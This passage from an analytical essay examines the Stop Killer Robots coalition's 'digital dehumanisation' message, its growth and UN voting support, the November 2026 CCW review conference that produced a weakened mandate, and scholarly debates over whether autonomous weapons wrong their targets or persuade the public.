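As Minor had acknowledged, the proposed treaty would not cover the systems used in Gaza, because a person formally approves each strike. But the idea of digital dehumanisation does cover them, and the case resembles Nolan's example of the immigration officers. So the coalition told the UN that a treaty on autonomous weapons "alone may not be enough" and asked states to consider further legal instruments.

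The argument depends on how little checking took place, and for evidence of that the coalition relied on an investigation by *+972 Magazine* and a briefing by Human Rights Watch. Even if those accounts are right, they don't settle what the law should require. A government could answer that it can keep using the software if its officers have more time and better evidence for each decision.

Article 36 rejected that answer for the time being. In March 2026 Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by Moyes with Albane Guyot, called on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules are in place. The rules it proposed would:

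- prevent AI-driven systems from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions
- recognise people's right to refuse to have their personal data used in such systems
- require states to be open about the targeting functions they use and the harm these cause

The coalition had asked the UN for strong regulation to prevent "unacceptable uses", and its former coordinator was now asking for more. Article 36 argued that the pattern so far, of more attacks with "scant human evaluation", should outweigh hypothetical benefits to civilians. The right to refuse would be hard to enforce against a foreign army that gathers its own intelligence, but more practical against private companies, which Article 36 also wants to bind. Moyes and Guyot didn't use the term digital dehumanisation, though they warned against treating people "en masse as objects to be processed".

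### Members, states and votes

The coalition grew from 174 member organisations in March 2021, just before the change of coordinator took full effect, to 301 in 76 countries at the end of 2025. The table shows its later growth alongside two measures of government support. The 2021 count of states comes from Amnesty, the 2025 count from Human Rights Watch, and the other figures from the coalition.

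| Date | Member organisations | States in favour of binding rules | Votes for that year's UN resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 183 | 66 (November 2021) | no resolution |
| March 2023 | 232 | 90 (end of 2022) | no resolution |
| March 2024 | 253 | 117 | 164 (2023) |
| March 2025 | 274 | more than 120 | 166 (2024) |
| December 2025 | 301 | at least 129 | 164 (2025) |

These figures do not show that the new message had any effect. Membership rose by only nine in the year of the rebrand and by 49 the next year. The Digital Dehumanisation campaign ran for only the last few months of that second year, and the coalition also gave its members $309,200 in grants during the year. ChatGPT appeared in the same month as the campaign, and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza drew attention to military AI. The coalition's reports contain no survey asking new members why they joined, which would be needed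 to separate these possible causes.

The count of states may also have risen partly because researchers looked at more countries. Automated Decision Research, which keeps the coalition's list of government positions, profiled 135 countries in its 2022 report, 186 in 2023 and all 193 UN members in 2024. Governments had other reasons to change their positions, including the joint appeal by Guterres and the ICRC and the regional conferences in Latin America, the Caribbean and West Africa.

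Support in the General Assembly has barely changed since its first resolution on autonomous weapons. The coalition lobbied 171 governments directly before the 2023 committee vote, in which five states voted against and eight abstained. The resolutions were much milder than the coalition's demands. In 2025 the Assembly asked CCW members to finish work on the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". A government can support that request without favouring a ban on weapons that target people.

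Stop Killer Robots' 2022 report listed nine steering committee members, including the Association for Aid Relief Japan and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. By the 2024 report, both had left, and the Cultural Youth Movement Education Foundation and Protection had joined. These departures are not evidence of a protest against the new message. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty and Article 36 all remained on the committee.

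### The review conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations grew inside the CCW as well. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to move towards negotiations based on the chair's draft, the "rolling text", and by November the number had risen to 46. On 22 October 2026 a group of 50 states, including France and Germany, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. The group wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year.

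The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. By its mid-point, the coalition counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, as it announced in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. These states were a large majority of the CCW's members, but they needed consensus.

Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to the pro-treaty group Lex International, described how the text was weakened. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. During the last night, its supporters agreed to replace "protocol" with "instrument" and accepted that this might contain non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both wordings. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate",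 and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

States agreed to draw up an instrument by consensus, with 2028 as the target date, and left open whether it will be legally binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quoted the coalition's complaint about a "watered-down mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quoted the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, as welcoming "a significant step forward".

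The wording is some progress because it lets states draft an instrument, whereas the CCW's expert group had previously worked on a set of elements for one. But Russia or the United States can still block the result.

The demand most closely tied to the new message, a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, fared worse. In March 2025 the coalition told the CCW that the rolling text did not include this ban, but still urged states to turn the text into law. The later offer by 46 states to negotiate on the basis of that text was therefore not an endorsement of the ban. Elsewhere in the UN system, Morris Tidball-Binz, the special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had recommended the ban to the Human Rights Council in June 2024.

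In September 2026 the CCW's expert group adopted a report that Løvold described as heavily watered down, with the United States and Russia weakening the text. A ban on targeting people is unlikely to have entered the draft while other provisions were getting weaker. The mandate of November 2026 doesn't require the new instrument to prohibit any weapon, although governments can still propose a ban on targeting people during the drafting.

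## Objections to the argument and to the strategy

Few critics have written about the October 2021 rebrand. Most published objections concern either the older claim that a machine does people a special wrong by selecting and killing them, or the way the coalition has campaigned since 2013. Much of the work on strategy predates the rebrand or deals mainly with the years before it.

The phrase "killer robots" drew complaints from the start. Around the time of the 2013 launch, Gregory McNeal of *Forbes* accused Human Rights Watch of "using scare tactics to simplify and amplify messages", as quoted by Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics. McNeal considered the issues "highly complex" and objected that the phrase was central to the campaign. The coalition kept the phrase in its 2021 rebrand, so the change did not address his objection.

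### Is being killed by a machine a distinct wrong?

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, argued in *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that opponents of autonomous weapons compare them with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, resists fear and rage, and does what he intends. Real soldiers fall far short of this. Citing decades of psychological research, Heller concluded that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law of war better than people ever have.

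He also denied that such a weapon decides anything, because it only follows targeting rules that people gave it. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, summarise his precedents before disputing them. They include the CAPTOR, a sea mine that releases a torpedo when it detects a submarine, and "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot into an area without knowing whom they might hit. If armies have long killed people they never saw, a weapon that does the same is not obviously a new kind of wrong.

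In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) found further support in the law of war. He observed that the law sorts people into pairs of categories, such as combatant and civilian, and generally relies on what an attacker can see. An army may shoot a uniformed soldier who has no intention of fighting. A soldier who wants to surrender has not legally surrendered until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. Heller called this the law's "machine logic". He accepted that some cases, such as boys playing with toy guns, need human judgement, but thought most do not.

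Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, one of the coalition's founders. They replied that knowing a target's characteristics is different from understanding that the target is a person. A soldier who fires blindly into an area still knows what it means to kill someone and can answer for it. They argued that the law assumes such an agent, even a flawed one, so their case does not require soldiers to be good.

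The difference identified in this reply is real but narrow. A gunner who shells a map reference never considers the individual victims either, but he chooses the place and time, which the user of an autonomous weapon may not. That makes the weapon harder to control. Whether it also wrongs the victim depends on whether a person is owed some human consideration before being killed, and the two sides assume different answers to that question.

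Heller judges weapons by their results. He would allow an autonomous weapon only in situations where the state can prove that it obeys the law at least as well as human soldiers. He expects machines to meet that standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, and perhaps never in dense cities. He wrote that he will happily join the coalition if they never meet it, but he thinks it would be ethically problematic to reject machines that do and accept more civilian deaths. Supporters of the dignity argument have to answer either that the extra deaths would not occur or that the principle is worth them.

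The practical disagreement is smaller than the philosophical one. Heller's most confident predictions are about combat in the air and at sea, where targets are mostly aircraft, ships and missiles. The coalition would permit weapons aimed at objects as long as people control them, so those predictions fall largely outside its proposed ban on anti-personnel weapons.

Heller's critics also doubted his evidence. Schwarz and Renic pointed out that he took one accuracy figure, 94.78% for object recognition, from a company's own material, and another from a promotional video for a scanner that finds concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels. By Heller's account, Marta Bo argued in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that nobody can fairly compare machines' errors with soldiers' while statistics on the soldiers are missing. Heller agreed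 that companies' claims deserve scepticism, but answered that soldiers also have biases, and that no exercise can expose them to a realistic fear of death. A proper comparison would need machines and soldiers to face the same combat situations, which he conceded psychologists cannot fully reproduce.

### What automated killing does to its users

Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, had already made an argument that relied less on comparing error rates. They accepted that soldiers commit atrocities out of rage, but argued that some of the worst killing in history was cold and systematic. One example they give is the Second Boer War, when British troops under Herbert Kitchener cleared the country in organised drives and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded.

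They described how such killing degrades its targets. An army puts people into a fixed category, which hides individual differences that might show that an attack is unjust. People in that category have no chance to show they are innocent, and with an autonomous weapon, they cannot even find out how software combined their data to label them an enemy.

Renic and Schwarz added that the users lose something too, because responsibility spreads across the system, authorisation from above replaces personal judgement, and routine dulls any remaining doubts. Their argument goes further than the coalition's definition, which covers only the people whom the machine processes.

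However, Kitchener's army had no software. People did the killing, so the history shows that killing by category makes cruelty easier, but not how much autonomy would add. *A Survey of Military Combatants to Establish Self-Dehumanization’s Construct Validity* offers some evidence about users. It covers 503 Ukrainian combatants who had used lethal force. Those who saw themselves as emotionless instruments were more likely to focus single-mindedly on killing and to report a desire to commit war crimes. This suggests that unemotional fighters are not necessarily restrained, but the survey did not concern autonomous weapons, and killing may have changed how these soldiers saw themselves rather than the reverse.

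Article 36 used a similar argument against the claim that machines would commit fewer atrocities. The claim's best-known defender, the roboticist Ron Arkin, argues that a machine would feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge. In *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?*, a paper for Article 36, James Dawes (2022) replied that atrocities generally come from systems, not cruel personalities. Research after the Holocaust found no trait that set perpetrators apart from millions of ordinary people. Dawes, who has interviewed war criminals, described how training led them to overcome their inhibitions in small steps.

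Dawes also argued that people will program and reprogram these weapons, and that some governments care little about the law. Dawes added that most civilian harm in war comes from mistakes and from "collateral damage" that armies have come to accept, so weapons that never act out of rage would not prevent most of it.

The paper answers Arkin convincingly, because removing emotion does not remove the orders, data or policies that lead to atrocities. But it does not show that autonomous weapons would cause more atrocities overall. A commander might not find soldiers willing to carry out a massacre, which supports Dawes. Heller, however, considers compassion an unreliable safeguard, because soldiers also bring biases and negative emotions.

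### One term for a refused benefit and a killing

The coalition places very different harms side by side. Stop Killer Robots' *spread the word* includes an appeal for supporters' stories that mentions "creeping automation in society" in one sentence and "the automation of killing" in the next. Connolly had conceded that the harms differ in severity, but they also differ legally.

A welfare claimant who is wrongly refused is entitled to the money, but an enemy soldier has no similar entitlement to be spared, because the law of war lets an army attack him for being a soldier. The claimant's complaint is usually about a mistake or the lack of an appeal, so better software with a proper appeals process would largely resolve it. The coalition objects to an autonomous weapon attacking the soldier even if the weapon makes no mistake.

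A related difficulty is that the definition covers automated decisions that "negatively affect" people's lives, so a program that processes two applicants as data dehumanises the one it refuses but not the one it pays. If the processing is wrong, the program wrongs them both, and if the harm is what makes it wrong, it is unclear what "dehumanisation" adds. The coalition's best answer is probably that the wrong is imposing a serious harm on someone whom no human has considered. That answer is coherent, but it makes the lack of a human decision more important than the processing of people as data.

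The comparison works better for policing, which the coalition's vision statement also covers. Before shooting someone, a police officer has to judge whether that person is an immediate threat, much as a welfare officer should look at an individual claim. Officers may not shoot people for belonging to a category. A machine that fires on a crowd because of how the crowd moves does not make the individual judgement that the law requires.

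Psychology offers some support for using one term. In *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, Lushenko (2025) distinguished two forms of dehumanisation. The "animalistic" form likens people to animals and works through contempt or disgust. The "mechanistic" form, which he noted is also called "digital", treats them as objects and works through "cold indifference". Indifference fairly describes the officials in Nolan's account of bureaucracy, and it could equally describe a distant drone operator. But that description may not fit when software refuses a claim or launches a strike on its own, because indifference is a state of mind and there may be nobody present to feel it.

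### Whether the message persuades

Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), who did not oppose a ban, asked in *When stigmatization does not work* why ten years of campaigning had not produced one. In their account, the coalition copied the campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, which stigmatised each weapon so strongly that governments banned it in much less than ten years. They argued that autonomy is harder to stigmatise because it is harder to define. Missile defences, drones and even landmines have some autonomy. Campaigners simplified the issue, and because films like *The Terminator* were already familiar, the public got a distorted picture that opponents could easily dismiss.

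The two political scientists called the result "over-securitization". The coalition gained supporters and made the danger feel more urgent, but neither led to a treaty. The political scientists suggested a debate among experts aimed at the minimum all sides could accept.

They submitted the article in November 2021, a month after the relaunch, and it appeared in January 2023. They reported no "substantial change in the Campaign's message", which is fair if the message means the demand for a treaty, but not if it includes the reasons for that demand. In the rebrand, the coalition dropped its dystopian imagery, which they might welcome, but it also tried to attract a wider range of supporters, a strategy they thought would not bring about a ban.

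They may also have put too much weight on the message. Campaigners won the landmine and cluster munition treaties by working outside the CCW, in forums where no single government could block them. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) attributed much of the difficulty to the military value of autonomy, which states are reluctant to give up. At the review conference of November 2026, most of the CCW's members favoured binding rules, but Russia could still prevent a mandate to negotiate them, and a better slogan would not have removed that power.

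Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, compared the coalition with the same three earlier campaigns and recommended changes to its argument, the kind of treaty it wanted and its choice of forum. They advised against relying on the claim that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate. An article they published in 2019 was subtitled "Put Human Dignity First". Both articles came out before the rebrand, so neither assesses it. If anything, the new message partly follows their advice, since digital dehumanisation is an argument about dignity. However, they made their case for dignity without needing to discuss welfare software.

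Paul Lushenko, who teaches at George Washington University, has tried to test whether dehumanisation affects public opinion. He quoted the coalition's 2024 warning about reducing people "to data points" and wrote that nobody had tested such claims empirically. He combined the two forms of dehumanisation with two kinds of drone.

| How people come to see the target | A person controls the drone | The drone selects and strikes by itself |
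|---|---|---|
| As less than human, through words | Officials and operators speak of targets in degrading terms | The same language accompanies a weapon built for faster strikes |
| As an object, through images or data | Operators see targets only through the drone's optics | Software classifies people, possibly with racial or gender bias |

The bottom right-hand cell is closest to the coalition's claim. Lushenko and his co-authors showed a representative sample of Americans words about targets or pictures of them, and varied whether an operator or a machine made the decision. They repeated the survey with a representative sample of Israelis to see whether the war in Gaza affected the answers. Lushenko expected images that present people as objects to influence support more than degrading words would. He gave no sample sizes or results. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies*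 (2026), a conference abstract from June, describes what appears to be the American part of the same study, also without results.

In earlier experiments by Lushenko's team, changing a target's skin colour, location, sex or gender role made little difference to Americans' support for drone strikes. Support was highest in the control groups, which did not get these details. Lushenko took this as a sign that people may support strikes less when they know more about the target. That fits the coalition's decision to tell human stories, although the experiments concerned drones with human operators.

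Clear results from the new study could show whether dehumanising images make the public more willing to support a strike, but not whether soldiers kill more readily, whether reducing people to data is wrong, or whether the coalition's message wins support for a treaty. To test the message, researchers would have to give some people the digital dehumanisation argument and others an older one, such as the risk to civilians, and then compare their views on a treaty.

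Other surveys suggest that public opinion is partly on the coalition's side. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) compares support in nine countries for six military uses of AI, three of them lethal. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. But its average score fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89, so people elsewhere supported it less than the other uses but did not clearly reject it. Among the lethal uses, respondents were most comfortable with decision support, which is awkward for the coalition because it widened its work in 2025 to include such software.

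These attitudes may also be less firm than they look. According to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, ordinary surveys often find opposition, while experiments in the United States suggest that support depends on the situation. Many of those experiments used "terrorist" targets, which may have raised approval. If opposition changes with the scenario, a moral message can rely on it less than the headline figures suggest.

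### Individual harms and large-scale risks

Some of the most serious arguments against autonomous weapons have little to do with how a machine treats any one person. If nobody has to operate each weapon, a small group could launch thousands. Two countries' systems could also react to each other faster than either government could intervene. Sauer's February 2021 argument for regulation relied on both strategic and ethical risks. Strategic arguments may persuade governments that care little about the dignity of enemy soldiers, and they also apply to weapons aimed at ships or radars.

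A message about data and dignity could draw attention away from these dangers. The 2020 vision statement gives some reason for concern, because none of its five goals mentions an arms race, escalation or the spread of weapons. But the coalition continued to warn of such dangers, writing of an "existential threat to humanity" in its 2021 annual report.

Dawes combined both kinds of argument in his 2022 paper for Article 36. He expected some autonomous weapons to be cheap and easy to mass-produce, and therefore very likely to reach armed groups. He cited Paul Scharre's warning of a "race to the bottom on safety", in which countries deploy weapons before they are ready to avoid falling behind. He also used the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", that small faults in complex, tightly connected systems can cascade into disasters whatever the operators do.

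Dawes then connected these dangers to dehumanisation. Drawing on the philosopher Jonathan Glover, he described how the wartime blockade of cities made it easier to accept bombing them, and how carpet-bombing made it easier to accept Hiroshima. Distance from the victims made each step easier. In this account, dehumanisation is one of the causes of mass killing, so campaigning against it is compatible with warning about large-scale risk.

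The connection is much weaker for escalation. Two navies' automatic defences could start a war by firing on each other's ships without any software classifying a person. A ban on anti-personnel weapons would not prevent this. Only the proposed treaty's rules on human control could. This would matter if campaigners had to give up part of the treaty to get an agreement. The digital dehumanisation argument is a reason to keep the ban on targeting people, but someone who mainly fears a war between major powers would have reason to prioritise the rules on control.
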